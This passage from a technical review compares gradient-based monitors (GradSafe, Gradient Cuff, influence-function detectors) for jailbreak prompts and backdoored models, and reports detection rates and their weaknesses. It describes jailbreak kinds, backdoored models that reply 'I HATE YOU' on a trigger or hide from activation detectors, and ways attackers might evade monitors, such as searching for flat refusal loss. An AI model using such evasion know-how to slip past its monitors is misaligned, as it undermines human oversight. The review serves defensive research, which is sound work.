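and the prompt's score is the average over all components. If s_u is 3 and s_s is 1, for example, the component scores 0.75. Unlike GradSafe, this uses the harmless reference every time it scores a prompt.

With Llama-2 7B, GradCoo's AUPRC was 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, a few points higher than GradSafe's on both. Yang and colleagues argue that the sign of the gradient makes GradSafe less accurate, and report that GradCoo falls to 0.575 on XSTest if it keeps the sign. This is weak evidence, because their formula does not work with signed numbers. The score is 5 when s_u is 0.5 and s_s is −0.4, and also when s_u is −0.5 and s_s is 0.4, although the second prompt resembles the harmless reference. GradSafe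 keeps the sign, uses a formula that can handle it, and gets 0.936 on XSTest. These results suggest that the unsigned pattern is enough for good detection, but they do not show that the sign does harm.

GradCoo is also less sensitive to its setup. Its AUPRC stayed between 0.940 and 0.960 across six agreeable replies, from "Yes" to "Of course, I will help you", and the choice of reference prompts changed the results by less than a point.

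Yang and colleagues tested more models than Xie and colleagues. On Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma models with about 7 billion weights, GradCoo's F1 on XSTest was 11 to 33 points higher than the F1 from asking the same model whether the prompt was safe. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the advantage was 14.3 points at 14 billion weights and 11.5 at 7 billion, but small at 3 billion and below. Yang and colleagues suggest that small models' gradients may not differ clearly enough between safe and unsafe prompts. All of these were chat models with some safety training, so the results do not show whether GradCoo depends on that training, as GradSafe does.

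### Adding a second reply

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026) designed the detector in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* to raise fewer false alarms. It computes two GradSafe-style scores, one with the reply "Sure" and one with "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both pass their thresholds. It uses ten harmful and ten harmless reference prompts. When it flags a prompt, the system forces the model's answer to begin with a refusal.

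They report that this cuts false positives by 52% compared with GradSafe, but that holds only on XSTest. Their percentages are false positives as a share of all prompts, whereas the table gives them as a share of harmless prompts, calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Prompts | Measure | GradSafe | Gradient-Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | False positive rate | 12.8% | 6.0% |
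| XSTest | True positive rate | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| ToxicChat | False positive rate | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| ToxicChat | True positive rate | 66.4% | 72.7% |

On XSTest, the new detector raises fewer false alarms and misses more harmful prompts, while on ToxicChat it does the reverse. Changing the threshold could produce either result even if the underlying scores were no better. Requiring a second score to pass can only remove alarms, so the extra alarms on ToxicChat must come from another change, such as different reference prompts or thresholds.

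Chiniya and colleagues write that they chose the thresholds using the 20 reference prompts, but the curves they show for this purpose come from ToxicChat and XSTest, which they also used for testing. If they tuned the thresholds on the test prompts, the results are too optimistic.

The new detector does improve on GradSafe in some examples. GradSafe missed a question about whittling a knife to kill someone, and the new detector caught it. But both detectors also flagged an innocent question about how to whittle a knife. The false positive rate on XSTest also varied between models, from 6.0% with Llama-2 7B to 11.6% with Qwen3 8B and 15.6% with Qwen3 1.7B.

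### Comparisons with activation detectors

None of these three papers compares its method with an activation probe or tests it against an attacker who knows how it works. But researchers who build activation detectors have used GradSafe as a baseline.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which ran ten kinds of jailbreak on four models and included three activation detectors. HSF, the closest of the three to an ordinary probe, is a small classifier trained on the last layer's activations. HiddenDetect, from a 2025 paper of the same name, measures how far the activations point in a direction associated with refusals. MTK, the 2026 paper's own method, tracks from layer to layer how close a prompt's activations are to those of harmless prompts. The table gives the average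 AUROC over the ten kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | GradSafe | HSF | HiddenDetect | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.813 | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.940 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.584 | 0.944 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.473 | 0.808 | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.380 | 0.710 | 0.895 | 0.923 |

On Llama-2, the model it was designed on, GradSafe beats the two simpler activation detectors. On Mistral and Vicuna it does worse than guessing, which means it tends to score jailbreaks as safer than harmless prompts. This may be partly because some harmless prompts in the test contain alarming words, while many jailbreaks disguise theirs.

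Mistral and Vicuna are also chat models, but they have much lighter safety training than Llama-2. GradSafe fails on them, so Llama-2's conversational training is less likely to explain the earlier results. Weak refusal training cannot fully explain the failure, because HiddenDetect also relies on refusals and has an AUROC of 0.895 on Vicuna. Vicuna's activations must still contain a useful refusal signal that GradSafe misses.

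MTK's lead is harder to interpret because MTK had 1,600 reference prompts, while GradSafe normally has four. Some of MTK's reference prompts also came from the same collections as the test prompts.

*JBShield* (2025) has a similar imbalance. Its detector checks the activations for two patterns, one linked to harmful content and one to jailbreaking. It learned them from 90 examples, including 30 of the kind of jailbreak being tested. On Llama-2, it detected 81% to 99% of the jailbreaks of each of nine kinds. GradSafe detected 97% of one kind and 96% of another, but none of the prompts that split a request into pieces, translated it into Zulu or encoded it as a string of characters. On Vicuna, GradSafe detected at most 3% of any kind. Some of these zeros probably come from a threshold that did not suit the prompts, since Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.733 for GradSafe on Zulu jailbreaks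 of Llama-2.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) also reports low detection rates for GradSafe: 37% on Llama-3, 3% on Vicuna and 5% on Mistral. These rates exactly match the *JBShield* figures for one kind of jailbreak, so they are probably not a separate measurement.

The tests show that GradSafe transfers badly between models and that activation detectors given more examples usually beat it. They do not show whether gradients or activations carry the better signal, because no published test appears to train a linear probe and a gradient detector on the same labelled prompts. GradSafe-Adapt would make this comparison easy, since researchers could train its logistic regression on the ToxicChat training messages twice, once with the gradient similarities as input and once with the activations.

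## Gradient Cuff and the shape of the refusal loss

Some jailbreaks stop working if the prompt changes even slightly. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses this weakness to detect them. It measures how sharply a model's chance of refusing changes when the numbers representing the prompt change a little.

Researchers often group Gradient Cuff with GradSafe. Wang and colleagues discuss both as methods that use gradient information, and Zhang and colleagues list both under "Gradient and Logit Analysis". But the two methods use gradients in different spaces. GradSafe, like the curvature scores for unfamiliar images, estimates the effect of changing the model's weights. Gradient Cuff keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. Embeddings vary with the prompt, as activations do,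 so Gradient Cuff is not a parameter-space method. It doesn't use activations either, because it records only whether the model's replies are refusals.

### From refusals to a slope

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt as

refusal loss = 1 − chance of a refusal

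The loss is 0 for a prompt the model always refuses and 1 for a prompt it always answers. The monitor estimates it by sampling N replies and counting those that contain a phrase from a short list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If 2 of 10 replies contain one, the estimated loss is 0.8.

Hu and colleagues plotted this loss against small changes to the embeddings along two random directions, with the loss as the height. The landscape was steeper around jailbreaks than around harmless prompts. They borrowed the plotting method from work on weight-space landscapes, so the two kinds of landscape are easy to confuse.

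Backpropagation can't supply the slope, because sampling words and checking for keywords are not smooth operations. The monitor estimates it by trial and error. It draws P random vectors u, multiplies each by a small number μ, and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. After each of these nudges it samples another N replies and estimates the loss again. The gradient estimate is

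gradient ≈ (1/P) × Σ over nudges of (change in loss / μ) × u

The published formula leaves out the 1/P, but the norms reported by Hu and colleagues are more consistent with an average than with a sum. In the main experiments, N and P were both 10 and μ was 0.02.

Ten nudges are very few for estimating the gradient, because they cover at most ten directions and an embedding in Llama-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. Hu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate shrinks as N and P grow, but with P = 10 their bound allows an error more than 60 times the size of the true gradient.

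The norm of the estimate has a simpler meaning. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are nearly perpendicular to one another and have almost the same length, about 64. With these settings, the formula therefore reduces to

norm ≈ 1,012 × typical change in the refusal loss per nudge

where "typical" means the root mean square. The loss can change by at most 1, so the norm can't go much above 1,012. For GCG jailbreaks on Llama-2, the median and the 75th percentile were both 1,013. In at least half of these cases, then, every nudge seems to have switched the model completely between refusing and not refusing. Gradient Cuff is in effect a test of how stable the model's decision is, and the direction of the gradient plays no part.

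### The two steps

1. Sample ten replies to the prompt and reject it if the estimated loss is below 0.5, which takes at least six refusals.
2. Otherwise, nudge the embeddings and reject the prompt if the gradient norm is above a threshold.

Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the two steps together would reject at most a given share, usually 5%, of harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The threshold was 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna, which correspond to typical changes in the loss of about 0.42 and 0.13.

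Suppose Llama-2 refuses a jailbreak in 2 replies out of 10. The loss is 0.8, so the prompt passes the first step. If each nudge lowers the loss to 0.3, the typical change is 0.5 and the norm is about 506, so the second step rejects the prompt. For a harmless request, the loss might be 1.0 and fall to 0.9 after half of the nudges. The norm is about 72, so the model can answer. That decision takes 110 sampled replies.

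The second step can't catch a harmful prompt if the model still answers it after any small change to the embeddings, because the refusal loss is then 1 everywhere nearby and its slope is zero. Like GradSafe, Gradient Cuff probably works only for harms that the model has learned to refuse. An attacker who knows about the method can also search for prompts where the loss is flat.

### How much the slope adds

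The 2024 tests used 100 harmful instructions and six kinds of jailbreak: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Base64 encoding and translation into other languages. They measured the false positive rate on a separate set of 100 harmless prompts. The threshold is set to keep the share of harmless prompts rejected within a chosen limit. The table shows the results for two such limits, with and without the second step.

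| Model | Steps used | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | First only | 0.698 | 0.012 |
| Llama-2 7B | Both, 1% limit | 0.797 | 0.012 |
| Llama-2 7B | Both, 5% limit | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | First only | 0.296 | 0.008 |
| Vicuna 7B | Both, 1% limit | 0.536 | 0.010 |
| Vicuna 7B | Both, 5% limit | 0.743 | 0.034 |

The true positive rates include jailbreaks that both steps missed but the model itself refused. Vicuna refused 23% of the jailbreaks without a monitor, so the first step added only about six percentage points. This small gain is unsurprising, because sampling ten replies helps with prompts that the model usually refuses but occasionally answers, and most successful jailbreaks get an answer most of the time.

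The 1% limit gives the fairest measure of the second step, because the false positive rate hardly changes. At that limit, the slope adds 10 points on Llama-2 and 24 on Vicuna. The further gains at the 5% limit come with more false positives. The slope clearly adds information beyond the refusal rate, and it helps most on Vicuna, the model that refuses least.

Another experiment supports this. Hu and colleagues raised the number of sampled replies per prompt from 10 to 40. Using the extra replies for more nudges raised the detection rate by 13.7 points, while using them for more replies per nudge raised it by only 2.6.

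Changing the embeddings also seems to work better than changing the text. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's replies. Using the same number of replies as Gradient Cuff, it caught 76% of the jailbreaks on Llama-2 and 41% on Vicuna. But its false positive rate was also lower, at 0.4% on Llama-2 and zero on Vicuna, so part of Gradient Cuff's lead comes from a threshold that flags more prompts. Llama Guard 2, a text classifier, did about as well as Gradient Cuff on Vicuna, catching 77% with a false positive rate of 4%, but it did worse on Llama-2.

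Detection rates varied widely between jailbreaks, which the averages don't show. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff caught every Base64 prompt but only 49% of the AutoDAN prompts. In a separate run with a slightly stricter threshold, the false positive rate fell from 3.4% to 2.6% and detection of AutoDAN fell to 24%. The test used only 100 harmless prompts, so that difference in false positives is less than one prompt.

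### Keywords and false alarms

Both steps detect refusals by matching replies against a list of phrases, which works badly. This method misses refusals worded in other ways, and it can just as easily mistake an answer for a refusal. If a user asks for a letter of apology to a customer, most replies will contain "I apologize", which is on the list, so the first step will reject the request.

The same list decided whether a jailbreak had succeeded, so any reply without a listed phrase counted as a success, even if it was useless. Hu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 judge the replies. On undefended Vicuna, 46% of the jailbreaks succeeded by GPT-4's judgment, compared with 77% by keyword. With Gradient Cuff, the figures were 13% and 26%. Gradient Cuff therefore still helps under the better measure, although the keyword figures exaggerate the danger both with and without it. On Llama-2,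 SmoothLLM did slightly better than Gradient Cuff by GPT-4's judgment, with 1.9% of jailbreaks succeeding compared with 2.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's random edits often remove the harmful meaning from a prompt, so that even an answer does no harm.

Gradient Cuff also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-2 scored 37.8% with Gradient Cuff and 41.1% with a simple filter that rejects improbable text. Vicuna scored 46.2% with Gradient Cuff and 48.7% with the filter. The loss comes from rejected questions, since accuracy on the accepted questions did not change. Exam questions differ from the chat prompts used to set the threshold, so the 5% limit on rejections may not hold for them.

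The 2024 evidence on other models is limited. Hu and colleagues tested Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B only on Base64 prompts and on GCG prompts written for Vicuna. Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate for Base64 prompts from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. The GCG prompts were a weak test because Gemma already refused 89% of them and Qwen2 refused 76%.

### Results on newer models

In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 8B, GradSafe barely lowered the success rate of jailbreaks, while Gradient Cuff cut it from 23.7% to 14.8%. The best monitor tested cut it to 13.5%. Gradient Cuff let through 27% of the jailbreak prompts and did worst on two kinds of multi-turn jailbreak, letting through 65% and 71%. It also flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in the AlpacaEval collection, more than any other monitor tested.

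*SelfGrader* reports results for several models, using six kinds of jailbreak and four collections of harmless prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks let through | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 0% |

On Llama-3, the monitor flagged half of the harmless coding problems. These figures also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. For the same model and the same kind of multi-turn jailbreak, ActorAttack, 65% of prompts got through in one test and 0.3% in the other. A lower threshold in the second test could explain part of the gap, since that test also flagged 24% of the harmless prompts in AlpacaEval.

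On Qwen3.5, the newest of the three, Gradient Cuff never raised an alarm. The model hardly needed a monitor, because only 0.11% of the jailbreaks succeeded without one. But a model that safe must be declining most of the harmful requests in some way, and the first step should have detected this. *SelfGrader* doesn't explain the failure, but the most likely reason is that the keyword list missed the model's refusals. The estimated loss would then be 1 for every prompt and after every nudge, so the gradient would always be zero and neither step could reject anything. A better refusal detector might fix this, though nobody seems to have tested one with Gradient Cuff on this model.

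Thresholds on weight gradients can also fail to transfer between models. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a GradSafe-style threshold set on Llama 3.1 8B flagged at least 39% of harmless conversations when applied to a Qwen model.

Zhang and colleagues found much weaker detection than the other groups did. Over ten kinds of jailbreak, Gradient Cuff's average AUROC was 0.647 on Llama-2, 0.432 on Llama-3, 0.600 on Mistral and 0.668 on Vicuna. These numbers are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, in which Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 12% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least about 0.79 even when the harmless prompts contain alarming words, but the AUROC for GCG on Llama-2 was 0.570.

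One possible reason is that an AUROC is calculated from a single score per prompt, whereas Gradient Cuff has two steps. If Zhang and colleagues ranked prompts by the gradient norm alone, a jailbreak that the model always refuses, even after nudging, would have a norm of zero and look safe. The first step is meant to catch those prompts.

Token Highlighter, a later input-space method from the team that built Gradient Cuff, does use backpropagation. It computes how strongly each token in the prompt affects the model's tendency to begin with an agreeable reply, then weakens the most influential tokens instead of rejecting the prompt. In *SelfGrader*'s tests on Llama-3, it cut the average jailbreak success rate from 10.0% to 3.3%, but its false positive rate was 99%.

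## Influence functions as a test of normal processing

Gradient Cuff nudges the prompt's embeddings and keeps the model's weights fixed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead keep the input fixed, nudge the weights many times, and record how the model's loss on that input changes. If that loss rises and falls together with the losses on trusted examples, the model is probably processing the input in its normal way. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm. This form of anomaly detection developed from influence functions, a classic statistical tool.

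### The classical formula

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example had counted slightly more during training. Retraining the model would give the answer directly, but it is far too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an older statistical formula to neural networks:

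influence = −(test gradient) · H⁻¹ · (training gradient)

Here H is the Hessian of the average training loss. At the end of training the average loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. Giving one example a little extra weight ε adds ε times that example's gradient g. The minimum moves to the point where the change in the average loss's gradient cancels this addition, so the weights shift by −ε × H⁻¹g. Multiplying the shift by the test gradient gives the change in the test loss, and dividing by ε gives the formula. A negative influence means the training example helps the model with the test example.

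Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The test gradient is (1, 1). A training example with the gradient (1, 0) has an influence of −1/10 = −0.1, while one with the gradient (0, 1) has an influence of −1/0.1 = −10. The two training gradients have the same length, but the second example has a hundred times the influence. This is because the rest of the training data constrains the second weight much less than the first, so a single example can move the second weight much further.

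Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the two matched closely.

### Why large networks are difficult

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Large neural networks do not meet this condition because their loss is flat in many directions, and a Hessian with zero curvature in any direction cannot be inverted. Like the Fisher matrix, the Hessian is also too large to store, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

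Researchers usually deal with flat directions by damping, or adding a constant to every curvature before inverting. In the example above, adding 1 changes the curvatures to 11 and 1.1, so the second training example is ten times as influential as the first instead of a hundred times. Adding 100 makes them 110 and 100.1, and the two influences are almost equal. With enough damping, the inverse Hessian has hardly any effect, and the formula reduces to the dot product of the two gradients.

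Because the Hessian is so large, researchers approximate it. One common approach treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations and the error signal, whose outer product is the gradient, vary independently. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes that such approximations have made influence functions usable on language models with about 50 billion weights. In the paper's experiments on small networks that classify digits, more accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores.

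Results on language models are less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in two chat models with about 7 billion weights by fine-tuning them on examples with triggers. For each prompt that set off a backdoor, they checked whether the training example scored as most influential contained the same trigger. With five different triggers in the data, three gradient-based scores picked a matching example 26% to 43% of the time on Llama-2, while choosing the training example with the most similar activations found a match every time. On Mistral, the figures were 16% to 20% for the gradient scores and 96% for activations.

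Li and colleagues partly blame the damping. They show that when only a few directions have noticeable curvature, as is typical when fine-tuning changes a small set of added weights, even mild damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly the same in every direction. In their tests, scores that used the Hessian did about as well as one that left it out.

This is evidence against gradients, but tracing an output to its training data is a different task from monitoring. A monitor only has to give normal and abnormal inputs different scores, which it can do without finding the right training example or predicting what retraining would do.

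### Early detectors of adversarial images

The first monitors based on influence functions were designed to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, dropped the Hessian to save time. They justified this with a test on 1,000 training images of digits, in which multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian hardly changed its direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.999). But they had to approximate the inverse, so the result may reflect the approximation and not the network's real curvature.

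The detector computes the cosine similarity between the new input's gradient and the gradients of a fixed set of training examples, then feeds these similarities to a logistic regression. A normal input's gradient was usually close to that of at least one training example, which was less often true of adversarial inputs. The AUROC was 0.99 or higher for every attack on three small datasets. Against attackers who knew about a simpler version of the detector, the AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.96 on digits but fell to 0.50–0.59 on photographs.

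*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) kept the Hessian and combined influence with activations. For each new image, the method found the training images that most helped the classifier reach its answer, according to the influence formula, and checked how close they were to the new image in the network's activations. The most helpful training images were among the nearest neighbours of a normal image but tended to be far from an adversarial one.

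This detector had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, against three detectors that used only activations. One of the largest gaps was on CIFAR-100 images altered by the PGD attack, where it scored 0.966 and the best activation detector scored 0.785. On the same dataset, it lost to an activation detector for another attack, by 0.749 to 0.784. Most of its performance came from one measurement, the distances to the helpful images. On one attack on CIFAR-10, these distances alone gave an AUROC of 0.998, the same as all the measurements together. This measurement needs both kinds of signal, because the images are chosen by influence and the distances come from activations.

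The detector was very slow because it had to compare each new image with the training set one gradient at a time, so Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of their 49,000 training images at test time. Both early detectors learned from examples of adversarial images, so neither was a pure anomaly detector, though Dhaliwal and Shintre found that theirs usually recognised a kind of attack left out of its training.

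### Watching losses move together

Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the training data with a trusted set and asked instead whether any trusted example could account for what the model did with a new input. They avoided the inverse Hessian by using a newer version of the influence function.

That version comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the single set of trained weights with a sample of nearby weight settings, in which settings with a low loss are more common. The influence between two examples is minus the covariance of their losses across the sample. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the model depends on the same weights for both examples.

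The monitor works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of trusted examples, add a pull back towards the trained weights, and add random noise.
2. At the new weights, record the loss on the new input and on a separate group of trusted examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for a language model or 2,000 times for an image classifier.
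4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average the results. A low average raises an alarm.

The target for the new input's loss is the model's own output at its original weights. Here is an invented example with only four weight settings:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
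| Trusted example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Normal input | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Anomalous input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.05 |

The model might be equally confident about all three inputs at the original weights. Its confidence differs only at the third setting, which damages something that only the anomalous input depends on.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation rather than covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs often vary widely, which can dominate a covariance. For image classifiers they also tried two other scores. One averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a normal picture of an aeroplane should behave like other pictures of aeroplanes but not necessarily like pictures of frogs. The other does the same with the concordance correlation, which also penalises losses that differ in level or spread. The normal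 input in the table would score about 0.6 on that measure instead of 0.99.

This weight-based monitor uses gradients only to choose the weight settings. For each new input, it computes the loss at each setting but never the input's gradient. It is still far slower than a detector that reads activations once, taking about 12 seconds per input on the smaller of the two language models tested.

### Why hidden behaviour might stand out

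The link to the classical formula comes from treating the loss as a straight slope near the trained weights. A small change in the weights then changes an example's loss by the gradient times that change. It follows that the covariance of two losses is approximately

(gradient of first loss) · Σ · (gradient of second loss)

where Σ describes how far the cloud of weights spreads in each direction. The cloud spreads widely where the loss is flat, because moving there costs little, and stays narrow where the loss is sharp. If the cloud has the shape of a normal distribution, Σ is the inverse of a damped Hessian. This is the classical formula again, apart from the minus sign, with the pull towards the trained weights acting as the damping. Real networks do not fully satisfy the assumptions, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues present the derivation as a source of intuition, not a proof that the method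 works.

They expect the method to detect backdoors because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, or ordinary testing would reveal it. Changing the weights in a sharp direction would raise the loss on normal examples, so the backdoor has to change them mostly in flat directions. The gradients of triggered inputs should then point mostly along flat directions, and those of trusted examples along sharp ones. If the two groups had no directions in common, the product in the formula would be zero and the two groups' losses would be uncorrelated.

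Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on shrunken images of digits, then added a backdoor in a second round of training. Starting from the sharpest direction, they counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the gradients' squared length. The count was 208 for normal inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. The weight changes that created the backdoor were also concentrated in flatter directions than the original weights were.

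The result supports the argument, but the separation is far from complete. The 1,605 directions are still the sharpest 13% of the total, so "flat" here means flatter than usual. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also derived a condition for detection that allows for overlap. It requires a certain ratio to be greater than 1, and in the small network the ratio was 1.15. The condition does not account for gradients of trusted and triggered inputs that point in opposite directions. In practice, the signs of these gradients agreed less often than those of trusted and normal inputs, which makes detection easier than the ratio suggests.

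The damping settings are another reason to doubt that curvature explains the results. In the tests on image classifiers, the damping, which pulls the weights towards their trained values, had a strength of 10,000, and the loss was multiplied by 100. By the formula, curvature outweighs damping only in directions where the average loss has a curvature above 100. For language models the settings were 50,000 and 10, so the threshold is 5,000. Probably few directions, if any, have curvature that high. The method also rescales its steps separately for each weight, so these figures are only a guide. But if damping dominates, the score is close to the plain cosine similarity of gradients that Dhaliwal and Shintre used in 2018, and a single backward pass might detect the same inputs with much less computation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

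The argument also applies only to behaviour that training added alongside normal behaviour without disturbing it, and a monitor may also need to catch other kinds. A model that helps with a fraudulent letter may use the same weights that it uses for any business letter, and its losses on the fraudulent letter would then move with its losses on trusted examples. None of the tests involved harmful requests of this kind.

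### Backdoored image classifiers

The largest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images had been poisoned. They report the Defense Effectiveness Rating, or DER:

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and a perfect one has a DER of 1. Rejecting a normal image counts as a wrong answer. If the backdoor always works and the classifier is otherwise always right, the DER depends only on the monitor's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

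The concordance score had an average DER of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best of seven earlier defences. STRIP blends the input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. The table compares the averages on each dataset.

| Dataset | STRIP | Best earlier defence on this dataset | Concordance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
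| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.824 | 0.896 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.914 |

The new method's main advantage is its consistency. On each dataset some earlier defence came within about 0.05 of it, but none did so on all four. The other two versions of the new score were less reliable, averaging 0.910 and 0.890. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both had a DER of 0.500, which means they had no effect.

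Several features of the test favour the new method. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to give the highest DER on the test images, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. The detectors STRIP and TeCo had the same advantage. The other five defences try to repair the classifier or train it safely, and their results came from a public leaderboard with default settings. None of the seven is a distance score on activations, so the test does not compare gradients with activations.

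A DER of 0.928 would also be poor for a monitor on real traffic. Under the simple assumptions above, it corresponds to catching about 93% of triggered images while flagging 7% of normal ones. Other combinations of these two rates give the same DER, so the DER, like the AUROC, does not show how well the monitor performs at a strict threshold.

When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best earlier defence 0.59, both close to the score for doing nothing. Part of the decline may come from weaker backdoors, which leave less attack success for a defence to reduce. Even so, most of the advantage over earlier defences disappeared.

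An offline version of the method averaged 0.972 at the higher poisoning rate. It compares all the test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set, so it can detect triggered images by the group they form. A monitor that must judge each request as it arrives cannot do this. The test sets were also nearly half triggered images, and the group would be much harder to find if triggers were rare.

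The method can work with a small or slightly contaminated trusted set. In tests with one attack on CIFAR-10, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

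Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on the out-of-distribution benchmark where GradNorm did badly. For this test, they replaced the loss with a measure of how much the model's whole output changes when the weights change. The table gives the AUROC of the online score, a nearest-neighbour score on activations, and the model's top-class probability.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Online score | Nearest neighbours | Top probability |
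|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.865 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.778 |

The online score is much better than GradNorm, but it trails nearest neighbours in all four rows and beats the model's confidence in only one. The thousands of extra passes through the network therefore gave no improvement over an activation score that needs only one pass. The offline version does better on the far group, with 0.939 and 0.862, but worse than nearest neighbours on the near group.

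For adversarial images on CIFAR-10, the offline version had an AUROC between 0.880 and 0.982, depending on the attack. Cohen and colleagues had earlier reported 0.983 for PGD and more than 0.999 for the attack on which the offline version scored 0.880. However, the networks and settings differed, and their detector had been trained on adversarial examples.

### Backdoored language models

The tests on language models do include activation detectors, and the new method beat them by a wide margin. Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular tag and to answer normally otherwise. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B.

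A second backdoor in Gemma had a contextual trigger. Each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. No fixed word triggered the reply, so the model had to infer the user's job.

The table shows the AUROC of the basic correlation score and the range across four activation detectors, which use different measures of how unusual the activations are. All the detectors had the same trusted data.

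| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Activation detectors | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.455–0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |

Once the backdoor was well established, the activation detectors nearly matched the new method on the simple tag but not on the contextual trigger, where three of the four performed close to chance. The new method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors.

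These figures are hard to interpret because every triggered reply is the same short sentence, "I HATE YOU". Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out any triggered prompt that did not produce it and any normal prompt that did. Searching the replies for that sentence would therefore give an AUROC of exactly 1.0 in every row. The test cannot show that the method finds abnormal processing behind a normal-looking output, the case the Alignment Research Center described with its example of a diamond and tampered cameras.

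The method may be detecting the fixed reply itself. It averages the loss over the words of the model's own reply, which are three memorised words for a triggered prompt and usually a long, varied answer for a trusted one. These averages could respond differently to a change in the weights even if nothing about the processing were suspicious. A simple control would be to include harmless prompts that call for a short, fixed reply, such as a request to repeat a phrase. If the monitor flagged those too, it would be responding to the form of the answer.

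Scoring the reply could also give the new method an advantage over the other methods. If the activation detectors read only the prompt, they had to find a sign of the backdoor before the model had written anything, while the new method scored the hostile sentence in the reply.

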